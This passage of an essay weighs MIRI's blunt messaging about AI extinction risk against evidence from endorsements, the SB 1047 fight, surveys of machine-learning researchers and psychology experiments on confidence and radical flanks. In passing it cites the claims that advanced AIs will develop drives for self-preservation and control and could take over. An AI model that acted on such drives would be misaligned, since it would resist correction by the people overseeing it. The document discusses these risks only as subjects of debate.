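Duleba replied that she might discuss such possibilities in a longer document, including one in which aliens buy scans of human brains, but that her audiences wouldn't find them reassuring and she didn't think they were a useful way to spend "weirdness points". Another commenter pointed out that she had just told the world MIRI wouldn't hoard those points, and argued that a straight shooter doesn't withhold information just because the audience might reason badly with it. A second MIRI employee said they would not use such confident language if they thought there was even a 10 percent chance that an AI would leave humanity some small future, but they thought the chance was far lower.

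The omission is defensible in a short speech, since hardly anyone would feel much better on learning that a few people might survive in an alien zoo. But MIRI was deciding what to mention partly by how listeners would react. Its diplomatic friends do the same, though they and MIRI differ in how much they leave out.

### Policymakers first, experts if possible

The strategy's main audience is policymakers and their staff. Some of them can't judge technical claims, so MIRI also wants to reach the people they ask for advice, especially advisers with national security experience. It wants to reach the general public too, because elected officials want to please voters. MIRI would love to persuade the people officials recognise as AI experts, but it doesn't expect to convince a supermajority of them and doesn't think it has to.

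The complaint that MIRI's style put off lab researchers partly misses the point for work published since 2024. The 2025 book was not for a researcher at OpenAI who had read the arguments years earlier, and MIRI could reasonably call it a success if its title annoyed a hundred such people but persuaded ten senators. However, many of the complaints concern earlier material for a technical audience, such as the 2021 conversations, the List of Lethalities and Soares's meetings with other researchers.

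The strategy also relies on technical people to scrutinize MIRI's arguments. Duleba calls them MIRI's biggest advocates and the audience least likely to fall for a charismatic opposing campaign. She wants discussions with them so that MIRI can put itself "on trial", and she says only technical audiences can hold it to a high standard. Technical people outside the labs could do this too, but lab researchers know the current systems best. If contempt or overstatement keeps them from responding, MIRI loses the scrutiny it asked for, regardless of what happens in Congress.

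MIRI also needs experts to help it persuade people. Soares suggests asking dismissive listeners what they know that the Nobel laureates, lab heads and most cited researchers don't. This works only while such people say publicly that the danger is serious. A senator's adviser who wants a second opinion on MIRI may well call someone who works at a lab.

### Seven requests for praise

MIRI's main evidence that bluntness works comes from *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025). Soares argues that people who fear AI should say what they actually believe "loudly and often", even if they work in policy, because listeners pick up on how a speaker feels about a belief and will treat it as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it.

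He describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried that AIs would improve themselves into a superintelligence that wiped us out. He thought this could start in as little as three years.

Soares had a better-documented test when he and Yudkowsky sought endorsements for their 2025 book, in which he says they "do not mince words". He thought they had approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. Most of the people they could reach through a distant acquaintance, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, gave a solid endorsement. Most celebrities they emailed without any connection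 did not reply. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, though some of the officials praised the book privately.

Five out of seven is a good result but a very small sample. Soares didn't pick the seven at random from all such professionals, and even if he had, the result would be compatible with a true rate of strong praise anywhere from about 29 to 96 percent (an exact 95 percent confidence interval). His count for the acquaintances is even less precise, since he says the table of attempts "quickly devolved into chaos".

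Soares prints statements from six people with national security backgrounds, apparently the same six who responded, and they vary in how far they endorse the book. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser, comes closest to endorsing its central claim, calling it a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Suzanne Spaulding, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, writes only that the issue demands attention. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first headed the Pentagon's joint AI centre, gave the qualified statement. He doubts that AI is on course to cause human extinction, but thinks the book's proposals deserve serious consideration.

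Shanahan may be the most useful case for MIRI. He rejected the main claim but still lent his name to the book's publicity, so extreme certainty didn't deter him. The endorsements are decent evidence against the view that nobody respectable will associate with this kind of language. Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, says they would have surprised him even if MIRI had cherry-picked as hard as it could, because endorsements like these are usually impossible to find. He also thinks the same praise would have surprised fewer people if the book had a vaguer title.

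But nobody sent the same people a hedged book, so we don't know whether they would have liked it more. The AI workers Soares asked, who matter most for the complaint about the labs, mostly said nothing, and he doesn't say how many he asked or who employed them. Their silence doesn't show that they rejected the book, since an employee might need the company's permission to speak, or might not want to recommend a book that says the company's main project will kill everyone. Still, the evidence for bluntness comes from an audience MIRI chose, so we can't learn much from it about lab researchers.

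### One veto, two readings

Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised friends who helped draft it to say much more explicitly that AI threatens extinction, and to include rules with real force. The first drafts had a little of that force, but the legislature took it out, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the weakened bill.

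One of the friends took this as proof that Soares's advice was dead wrong, arguing that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a slightly weaker one might have become law.

Soares drew the opposite lesson from the same defeat. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that regulation would make the United States fall behind China, and J. D. Vance, now vice president, saying that it would entrench the existing technology companies. Both spoke of AI as an ordinary young industry, so the message about extinction had not got through. Soares thinks the bill was partly to blame, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly respond by asking for annual reports, and politicians can tell when something is "fishy".

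He recognised that if both of them could fit the veto to what they already believed, it couldn't show who was right. Each had treated the defeat as support for their own view, but by Bayes' rule it supported neither, because it was about as likely under both.

In the comments under the essay, one critic asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, since the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares's reply calls the critic Buck, and he is evidently Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research. Soares answered that he had never wanted the same bill with a few more restrictions. He recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he warned that this could be hindsight.

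So the disagreement is largely about what the bill was for. If the aim was to pass a law, Shlegeris has the better argument, since Soares couldn't name anyone likely to be won over. If the aim was to teach politicians that some scientists expect extinction, Soares is right that they learned very little from a bill about annual reports. Shlegeris thought even the weak bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, and a failed bill with a clearer message wouldn't have.

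The friend later helped Soares judge which endorsements would impress people in Washington, and said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what people there could say. The friend still wasn't sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, and Soares reports the caveat that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

Shlegeris attributed the change in Washington almost entirely to better AI. Soares replied that congressional staff had been surprisingly receptive as early as summer 2023, and that blunt people had done much of the work of showing officials the evidence. Better AI and bluntness probably both helped, but these anecdotes aren't enough to tell how much each contributed. Yudkowsky's remark that politeness "wasn't working" doesn't separate the two effects either.

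### Courage without rudeness

Two footnotes limit how far Soares's essay can be used to defend bluntness. In one, he says that by cowardice he means what someone says, not their tone or demeanour, and acknowledges that perceived arrogance and overconfidence can annoy people and cause a backlash. In the other, he shows how to be both courageous and polite. A person can tell a senator what they believe, add that the senator needn't agree, offer to explain their reasons, and suggest working together in the meantime where their interests overlap.

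In a message that Bensinger passed on, Soares complained that people kept confusing "try naming your real worry" with "try being brazen/rude". He called politeness and courage, in his sense of the word, "nearly orthogonal axes", meaning that a speaker can have either without the other.

MIRI's defence therefore justifies stating certainty but not showing contempt. If Yudkowsky believes everyone will die, honesty is a good reason to say so, but not to call people fools or compare forecasters with a potted plant, and none of the five steps requires such insults.

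The defence doesn't depend on near-certainty either. One of Soares's examples of a courageous statement would suit a lab employee. The speaker says they are building superintelligence because they expect to do it better than the next person, but that nobody should be racing towards it and ideally every AI company would shut down. Soares thinks building it is perhaps a bit cowardly, but he counts the statement as courageous if the speaker means it. His examples of cowardice include a person who fears superintelligence but talks only about terrorists with bioweapons, and another who thinks the danger is substantial but calls it a tail risk.

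A commenter who rejects the book's central claim agreed with much of this. They suggested that a speaker could say, without embarrassment, that AI poses a real threat to humanity's existence and that society should do more about it. Another said their honest estimate of the risk was about 25 percent, so they couldn't truthfully announce that the whole thing was ridiculous and should stop. They could imagine many futures that a movement to stop AI would make much worse. They compared such a movement to the Iranian leftists who were sure the Shah's regime had to end, when what mattered was how it ended. If this person spoke candidly, their message would be more hedged than MIRI's.

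Shlegeris objected to a different piece of Soares's advice, which was to treat the danger as obvious and sensible. He agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but he thinks they should present a claim differently depending on whether the audience already accepts it, has never considered it, or disputes it. If someone presents a disputed claim as obvious, listeners wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots or doesn't know how many people disagree. They also lose an easy chance to say that it isn't obvious and ask for the reasons. Shlegeris admitted that he once came across this way in a talk where he wanted pushback but didn't signal it. He recommends stating the worry plainly while marking which parts the listener may find hard to accept.

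Soares agreed that nobody should condescend. He had mainly wanted to stop people from arguing so much about 25 versus 90 percent that they forget to say how reckless it is to build a superintelligence with so little understanding of what one is doing. That point is reasonable to make to a senator, who may never have thought about it. But a lab researcher has usually thought about it at length and disputes particular steps in the argument, so Shlegeris's advice matters most for the readers who complain about MIRI.

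Bensinger's own experience in 2026 suggests that candour and rudeness are easy to confuse in practice. He had accused Anthropic of an "egregious candor gap". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, once gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" when asked on stage, but the company's front page carried no urgent warning to the public. Bensinger thought it fair to judge the company by its average statement, weighted by how visible it tries to make each one. This is a serious charge, and somebody could check it by collecting the statements.

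The tweet that started the argument was much less careful. It criticised Anthropic and people around Open Philanthropy together, and mixed sarcastic criticisms into what looked like a summary of their views. Bensinger later called it sloppy and apologised for the confusion. He said that many milder conversations over the years hadn't seemed to produce a serious reckoning. He may be right about that, but he had to spend a good part of his replies explaining what he hadn't meant.

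### Leading with the strongest claim

When the 2025 book came out, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, criticised it in a short review on Twitter. Bensinger replied as if MacAskill were fairly content with how AI was going. Shlegeris told Bensinger that this was badly wrong. As Shlegeris understood it, MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover at around 5 percent, thought that risk was far too high, and considered the companies reckless. Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident, but he still thought the review played down MacAskill's worries and would mislead people.

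Shlegeris blamed the book for part of this. Its central claim is that superintelligence built on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. He and MacAskill reject that claim, and he thinks the book fails to justify it. Much weaker claims would support most of the same decisions, and he and MacAskill accept many of them, but the book doesn't emphasise them. He thought reviewers could fairly respond to the claim the book did emphasise.

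Bensinger came close to agreeing. He listed points he now thought MacAskill accepted, including that a slowdown would be good in principle, that the labs are wildly irresponsible and that governments should get very involved. He said these points were "overwhelmingly more important" to MIRI than whether the risk was 20 to 50 percent or worse. He asked only that critics also mention the points of agreement, especially in a review that a hundred thousand people might see.

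If that is what matters most to MIRI, its book's title encourages readers to argue about something else. A lab researcher who thinks the risk is 20 percent and would welcome a slowdown disagrees with the title and may never find out how much they have in common with MIRI. Greenblatt warned in 2024 that the more MIRI says things it can't defend against the best objections, the more its reasonable potential allies will have to distance themselves. But an extreme group may also make its moderate allies look more acceptable. Experimenters have studied this in other movements and call it the radical flank effect.

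MIRI's best answer is probably that it is losing and needs to gamble. Duleba told a commenter that "we mostly just expect to die" and that MIRI will keep trying while it can see any viable path. To see how this favours bluntness, suppose someone at MIRI thinks a careful campaign would reliably win modest rules and give humanity a 5 percent chance of survival. A blunt campaign would fail nine times in ten and leave the chance at 4 percent, but one time in ten it would win a halt that raises it to 50 percent. The blunt campaign would then give humanity an 8.6 percent chance overall (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 50), which makes it the better bet.

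Now suppose a lab researcher expects an 85 percent chance of survival with modest rules, 80 percent if a blunt campaign fails, and 95 percent if it wins a halt. If the blunt campaign again has a 10 percent chance of winning, the overall chance of survival is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 95, or 81.5 percent, so the careful campaign is better. A commenter on MIRI's strategy made this point without the numbers, writing that they were less pessimistic than MIRI and had longer timelines, so they thought taking bigger risks was probably bad in general.

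The case for bluntness thus depends heavily on the first of the five steps, which most lab researchers dispute. A researcher who disputes it could believe that MIRI is being honest, admire it for that, and still think that its campaign makes things worse.

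## What do surveys and experiments show about messages that persuade experts?

The arguments for and against bluntness both rely on guesses about how listeners react. In a small pilot study called *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked machine-learning researchers for their reactions to safety materials. Vael Gates had already interviewed roughly a hundred AI researchers about safety, and only 39 percent of them had heard of AI alignment.

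### Eight introductions to AI risk

Gates and Collin Burns randomly selected people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences, and paid those who took part to go through eight essays and talks. About 28 people rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. The table lists the items in Gates and Burns's overall order, with each item's approximate rank on each scale. Items with the same rank scored about the same.

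| Item | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, essays on how AI changes as it grows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, talk on what AI researchers think about risk | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, essay urging language researchers to engage with safety | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| John Schulman, answers to frequent arguments about alignment | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Stuart Russell, short essay on AI risk | 3 | 2 | 4 |
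| Paul Christiano, talk surveying alignment research | 4 | not given | 4 |
| Ajeya Cotra, essay on why alignment could be hard | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Joe Carlsmith, talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI | 5 | 3 | 5 |

MIRI wrote none of the eight items, so the pilot didn't measure how researchers react to Yudkowsky's prose. The closest in subject are probably Cotra's and Carlsmith's, which one commenter on the results thought were the most direct about existential risk. Both did badly, and Carlsmith's came last. Yet Carlsmith writes carefully and hedges a great deal, and he neither insulted anyone nor claimed to be nearly certain. In his 2021 report on the same topic, he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent. If the readers disliked his talk because of its subject, a gentler MIRI would have got much the same reaction.

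The written comments support this. Readers wanted to hear from AI researchers and see experimental evidence, and they disliked philosophical approaches. They asked for something realistic instead of speculative, and some disliked the focus on existential risk or the emphasis on fear. If MIRI had been more courteous, it could have addressed the complaint about fear only slightly, since it is hard to explain that everyone may die without frightening people. It would have needed different evidence or different authors to address the other complaints.

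The pilot has several weaknesses, most of which Gates acknowledged when asked. The items differed in content as well as style. A researcher could enjoy Steinhardt's essays and agree with them, yet see no new reason to worry about extinction. Nobody asked participants whether an item had changed their minds, so an item could score well by avoiding anything its readers dispute.

Gates and Burns also left the authors' names on the readings. Steinhardt, Bowman, Schulman and Russell are all well-known AI researchers, so the pilot can't separate the effect of their standing from the effect of their style. Standing can't explain everything, because Gates, who isn't an AI researcher, still came second. But the participants probably knew that Gates was running the survey and hadn't paid them yet. Gates doubted that this mattered much, because people seemed quite willing to criticise.

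All the participants went through the items in the same order, with Carlsmith's talk straight after Steinhardt's essays, so the talk may have suffered from the comparison. The differences among the top-rated items are also small. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, and a commenter calculated that a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 29 percent of the time if readers liked the two equally. That calculation treats the two sets of ratings as coming from different people. Since the same people gave both, a better test would compare each person's two scores.

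Gates and Burns thought that more short technical introductions would help, as would more collections of problems that machine-learning researchers could start on immediately. This fits the complaint about MIRI's tone less well than the complaint that MIRI gave willing researchers nothing to do.

### What Hobbhahn learned from academics

Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, described several years of conversations with colleagues in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022). He counted between 100 and 200 conversations, depending on the minimum length used. Most were with PhD students, and some took place beside a poster he had brought to meetings of young European researchers.

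People were more open to the subject than he had expected, but most "really dislike alarmist attitudes". If he began with extinction, they were less likely to take him seriously. He did better when he began with a technical problem, such as the fact that nobody can see why a neural network does what it does, and many of these conversations turned to extinction anyway after half an hour. He compared his listeners' reaction to his own when someone tells him that nuclear power plants or fertiliser will end civilisation, which he doubts because he can't think of how it would happen. Someone who has never heard how AI could kill everyone will similarly suspect that the speaker just wants attention.

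A speaker could follow this advice about the order in which to say things while being as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. But Hobbhahn also addressed how certain to sound. A commenter pointed out that his poster mentioned catastrophic outcomes from AI more powerful than humans, and asked what he considered too alarmist. He replied that saying there are plausible arguments for extinction but experts are highly uncertain was clearly more persuasive than saying "We're all gonna die".

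That is close to the comparison we want, but it is one man's impression. He didn't test each sentence on a separate group of listeners. The two sentences also differ in content. A listener can accept that experts are uncertain without accepting that everyone will probably die, so the hedged sentence may persuade more people partly because its claim is weaker.

Even his gentle approach seldom changed what people worked on. Many asked how they could contribute, but they were often more interested in describing their existing topic as safety research than in changing it. They knew that working on safety might make it harder to publish and get the next job. He eventually stopped trying to convert people. Instead, he explained why some researchers work on safety, then showed people how they could move into it from their own work. For example, he suggested interpretability to someone who studied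 neural networks.

Hobbhahn found that postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, although he had spoken to only a handful of professors. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports a similar pattern in a much larger survey of machine-learning researchers from summer 2022. People with five years' experience or less saw greater risks than those with more experience. Researchers who had thought more about human-level AI were also more worried. Thinking about the subject may have made them worried, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

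About a year after his essay, Hobbhahn added that he now talked mostly to lawmakers, journalists and people in civil society, and found them much more receptive. He still guessed that fewer than one in ten did anything substantial as a result. He hadn't talked to many academics since, so the improvement may come from the change of audience, from better AI or from practice.

### What 111 experts knew

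In a more recent survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked how much AI experts know about the arguments they reject. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses, or about 10 percent. He also included about a hundred PhD students, some twenty LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent worked in AI safety.

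Field asked them how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. For each one, these are the shares who had never heard of it or had only heard the name:

- **The alignment problem:** 33 percent.
- **Scalable oversight**, or how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves: 58 percent.
- **Instrumental convergence**, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on: 63 percent.
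- **Coherent extrapolated volition**, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed: 77 percent.

Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

A researcher who doesn't know what instrumental convergence is probably never got far enough into MIRI's case to be put off by its tone. These numbers may partly reflect unfamiliarity with jargon, since 41 percent were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning. A researcher may also understand an idea without knowing its name. Only 21 percent knew instrumental convergence fairly well, yet 51 percent agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

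Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both, since the two figures add up to 120 percent. One would expect a hedged warning to suit this group best, because they already think the subject deserves attention and find the usual claims about it too strong.

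Field thinks the scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. People who knew the ideas were less sceptical. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. But most of his correlations are weak. The one between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated is −0.23, so either answer accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Some of the correlation must also come from the safety researchers, because their job teaches them the vocabulary and attracts people who worry about the risks.

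Field then ran a small experiment. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the same nine statements before and after. One text was by Stuart Russell, one was an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, and one was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose for its vivid and emotional scenario. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and he found no significant difference between the texts. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. One participant complained that a reading had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

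The survey was too small to rule out an effect of style. Only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 for each text. When comparing the groups' final answers, a study of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one full point on the five-point scale, and a five-minute reading would rarely move anyone that far. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading helps somewhat, but the survey could still have missed an effect of ordinary size.

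Field's respondents also differ from the safety researchers at AI labs in this dispute, who usually know the vocabulary of AI safety and often learned it from LessWrong. At most about 18 respondents worked in industry, and Field doesn't say for which companies.

### Confident witnesses and confident advisers

Psychologists have studied expressed certainty much more carefully, though with subjects far from AI. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues tested what happens when a confident witness turns out to be wrong in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes their two experiments.

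In the first experiment, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some doubt, and in half the versions the witness had made a mistake about when a thief left a room. Students found the confident witness more credible than the doubtful one when there was no mistake, but less credible when there was. In the second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They believed the confident one until they learned that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they preferred the other.

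MIRI's critics treat Yudkowsky somewhat like that witness. They bring up his forecast about the Higgs boson, for instance, although it has no direct bearing on alignment. The experiments suggest that such mistakes hurt his credibility more than they would if he had sounded less sure. But the students had only the transcript to go on, while an alignment researcher can examine Yudkowsky's argument and has less need to judge it by his record. In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that credibility depended on whether a witness had been justified in believing what they said, so an understandable mistake should do less damage.

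Nobody can yet check MIRI's prediction of extinction. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, studied how people respond to advisers they can't check. Participants, nearly all students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received advice and could then revise their guesses. The confident advisers claimed to be 95 percent sure on average, and the unconfident ones 30 percent. The experimenters decided separately whether the advice would be right, so confidence was no guide to accuracy.

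In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. They rated confident advisers slightly higher than unconfident ones if the advice had been right (4.00 against 3.67 on a five-point scale) and clearly lower if it had been wrong (2.23 against 2.84). The second study, with 377 people, included a group who never learned whether the advice was right. This group rated the confident advisers as more credible (3.54 against 3.20) and followed their advice much more closely.

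Sah and colleagues measured how closely people followed advice by dividing how far they moved toward it by the gap between their first guess and the advice. Someone who guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 160 scores 0.5. Without feedback, the average score was 0.93 for confident advisers and 0.60 for unconfident ones, and the quality of the advice made no difference.

This finding seems to favor MIRI, whose main forecast nobody can check in time, but it probably applies better to senators than to lab researchers. The participants knew that their adviser had seen a photograph of the whole body, so they had good reason to defer. A senator is in a similar position, because they know little about AI and can't easily test what anyone says about it. A lab researcher who works with AI systems every day is more likely to think that they have better information than Yudkowsky.

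Some participants in the second study could give up a lottery ticket to learn whether the advice had been right. Fifty-three percent of those with an unconfident adviser did so at least once, compared with 35 percent of those with a confident one. If policymakers behave the same way, near-certainty may win them over but also make them less likely to ask for a second opinion. MIRI says it wants technical people to scrutinise its arguments, so it should count this as a drawback.

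A speaker can also sound confident without claiming to be certain. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated confidence from certainty in eleven studies with 4,806 participants. In many of the studies, people forecast the results of sports matches. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), some advisers said they were not sure but thought the Chicago Cubs would win. Others said the Cubs would win, or gave them a 57 percent chance.

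People thought less of advisers who said they weren't sure, but not of those who gave a probability or a range. When they had to choose between two advisers, most chose the one who gave uncertain advice. They did dislike it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably". Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later put ranges around numerical forecasts, and in all but one of those studies participants were at least as likely to follow the advice with a range as without one.

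MIRI could probably speak firmly and still give a number. Soares did this in 2022 when he put the chance of ruin above 90 percent, whereas the title of the 2025 book gives no number and leaves no room for doubt. Yudkowsky's dislike of p(doom) may make him less persuasive, even if his reasons for it are good. An adviser who claims to be sure who will win a baseball game looks foolish because everyone knows that nobody can be certain. However, MIRI thinks its forecast is more like saying that Magnus Carlsen will beat an amateur, and nobody would think more highly of a chess expert who put that at 57 percent.

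Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, compared how more and less reflective people judge forecasters' confidence. They measured reflectiveness with a short test of puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident forecasters knew more, unless something suggested that the situation was close to certain.

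Of these experiments, this one probably tells us the most about lab researchers, who would mostly do well on such puzzles. It predicts that a 99 percent estimate of doom will sound incompetent to a researcher who thinks the future of AI is highly uncertain, and reasonable to one who already thinks the outcome is nearly settled. If so, MIRI's certainty does harm mainly among the people it still has to convince. But the forecasts were about investments, products and sports, and no participant was judging a claim in their own profession.

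Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. MIRI is far less sure of when and how doom would come than of doom itself, but a reader who remembers only the slogan will miss this variation.

### Does a radical group help the moderates?

Even if MIRI persuades no one at the labs, it might make moderate safety teams look reasonable through the radical flank effect. The effect can also be negative, when extremists discredit the whole movement.

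Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 Americans, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. Each person read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The first group's agenda and tactics were each either moderate or radical. In the climate experiment, the radical agenda was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics included damaging companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

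In two experiments, radical tactics by one group increased support for a moderate group in the same movement. Support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale for the moderate animal-rights group, and from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 for the moderate climate group. Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. The moderates seemed less extreme by contrast, and people identified with them more. A radical agenda did not reliably raise support for the moderates in either experiment. The radical group itself lost support in both, whether its agenda or its tactics were radical.

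MIRI has a radical agenda but ordinary tactics. It campaigns for a halt with books, interviews and meetings, and the airstrikes Yudkowsky wrote about were for states to carry out. If the results carry over, MIRI's radical agenda loses it support and moderate groups gain little or nothing. In the animal-rights experiment, average support for the first group was 4.46 out of 7 with the moderate agenda and 2.53 with the radical one.

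Insults are harder to classify. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property, and reports three experiments in which such tactics lowered support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. If insults belong in this category, they might hurt MIRI while making politer safety researchers look better. But a contemptuous tweet is much milder than throwing stones at someone's car, so the results may not apply to it.

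Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour a positive effect, because people read about the two groups one after the other. They also warn that opponents can undo the effect by persuading the public that the two groups are the same. People who call everyone worried about AI a "doomer" are doing roughly that, and a lab safety researcher may reasonably fear it.

Later experiments gave mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, used made-up newspaper articles about a British campaign over university catering (485 participants) and an American campaign against fracking (455). In the first study, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the second, it only lowered support for the radicals. People in the second study who sympathised with the cause also reacted more strongly to the tactics. This could matter for MIRI, since many safety researchers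 at the labs sympathise with its cause. But all the participants were outsiders judging groups they had just read about, whereas lab researchers have known MIRI for years, and MIRI tells them that their own work is part of the problem.

### What a direct test would need

None of these studies showed lab researchers the same MIRI argument in two styles. Researchers at Google DeepMind rated their agreement with each claim in the List of Lethalities, but those ratings don't measure the effect of its tone.

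An experiment could separate the effect of tone from the effect of certainty, which critics mix together when they recall MIRI. It would compare four versions of the same argument, with or without the contempt, and with the chance of doom given as either 99 or 60 percent. The difficulty would be finding enough readers. The experimenter would need about 390 for each tone, or 780 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. The same 780 could be used to compare the two levels of certainty. At Field's response rate, recruiting them would mean writing to about 7,800 people, probably far more than work on safety at the frontier labs, so most of the readers would have to come from elsewhere.

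The experimenter would also have to let people stop reading, because the charge against MIRI is that researchers stopped reading. Gates and Burns paid their participants to get through about three and a half hours of material, and Field's participants had agreed to read a passage and answer questions about it. The experimenter would instead have to send out the four versions without paying anyone to finish, record where each reader stopped, and ask months later whether those who finished had written a reply or changed what they were working on.

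## Did lab researchers in fact ignore MIRI?

Without such an experiment, the best evidence is what lab researchers have said and done in public. Several have explained what they read of MIRI's work and where they disagree with it, but fewer have said whether it changed what they do. Nearly all who have spoken up work on safety and don't mind arguing in public, so they may not be typical of their colleagues.

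### Two debates in late 2021

Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky began a typed debate on 5 September 2021, with colleagues watching. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Ngo as "now at OpenAI", so he may not have started there when the debate began. In the first log, Yudkowsky introduces himself as someone who thinks alignment is "really actually quite extremely difficult".

They misunderstood each other over the word "miracle" in their second conversation, later that month. Yudkowsky had said that people should prepare for one. Ngo took a miracle to be an event with almost no chance of happening, so he hadn't read this as practical advice. Yudkowsky replied that events like that aren't much use in plans. Ngo then asked how likely a miracle was to save us. Yudkowsky was reluctant to give a number but said less than 10 percent, largely because humanity seemed unprepared to take advantage of a lucky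 surprise. Ngo wrote that he was now much less sure how far they disagreed, at least about how AI minds work.

Yudkowsky's word choice had made him sound more certain than he was, and Ngo learned this only because he could ask him. A lab researcher who could only read what Yudkowsky wrote would have kept thinking that he saw no realistic hope.

They had more trouble with a question about evidence. Yudkowsky's case relied on expected utility theory, which describes an agent as weighing each outcome by its likelihood and by how much the agent wants it. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky answered that its predictions are so basic that people mistake them for common sense, as they do with evolutionary psychology's prediction that humans enjoy sex. Ngo replied that people easily become too attached to a theory that fits what they already know, and that new predictions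 are the main protection against this.

Soares, who was moderating, thought they were going in circles and suggested that each man paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said he would find this harder than usual, because "epistemic helplessness" was painful to type out. They took a break and changed the subject. Yudkowsky had passed up a chance to paraphrase an opponent, and Christiano later doubted that he could state an opponent's view convincingly.

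They next discussed how governments would react to AI. Ngo suggested that COVID-19 might show they will restrict a new technology at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic and wrote, "This isn't sane." Soares told Yudkowsky to be careful about attacking the person. Ngo calmly explained that he was pointing out that Yudkowsky kept choosing the pessimistic interpretation, not making a prediction, and he went on asking questions. Ngo had already said, about 15 minutes before the insult, that the format was giving them diminishing returns.

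Ngo had written up his own position by 25 September. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* presents it along with other people's comments. He criticised Yudkowsky again the following year. The rudeness evidently didn't stop him from answering, though someone who has agreed to hours of public debate is probably harder to put off than most.

Rohin Shah of DeepMind joined in November. He had drafted a summary of the debate for his newsletter and sent it to both men to correct. The draft described Yudkowsky's "main argument", and that phrase is the first thing he and Shah disagree about in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). Yudkowsky asked people not to call anything his main argument unless he had done so himself. He had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions and would have emphasised other points for someone else.

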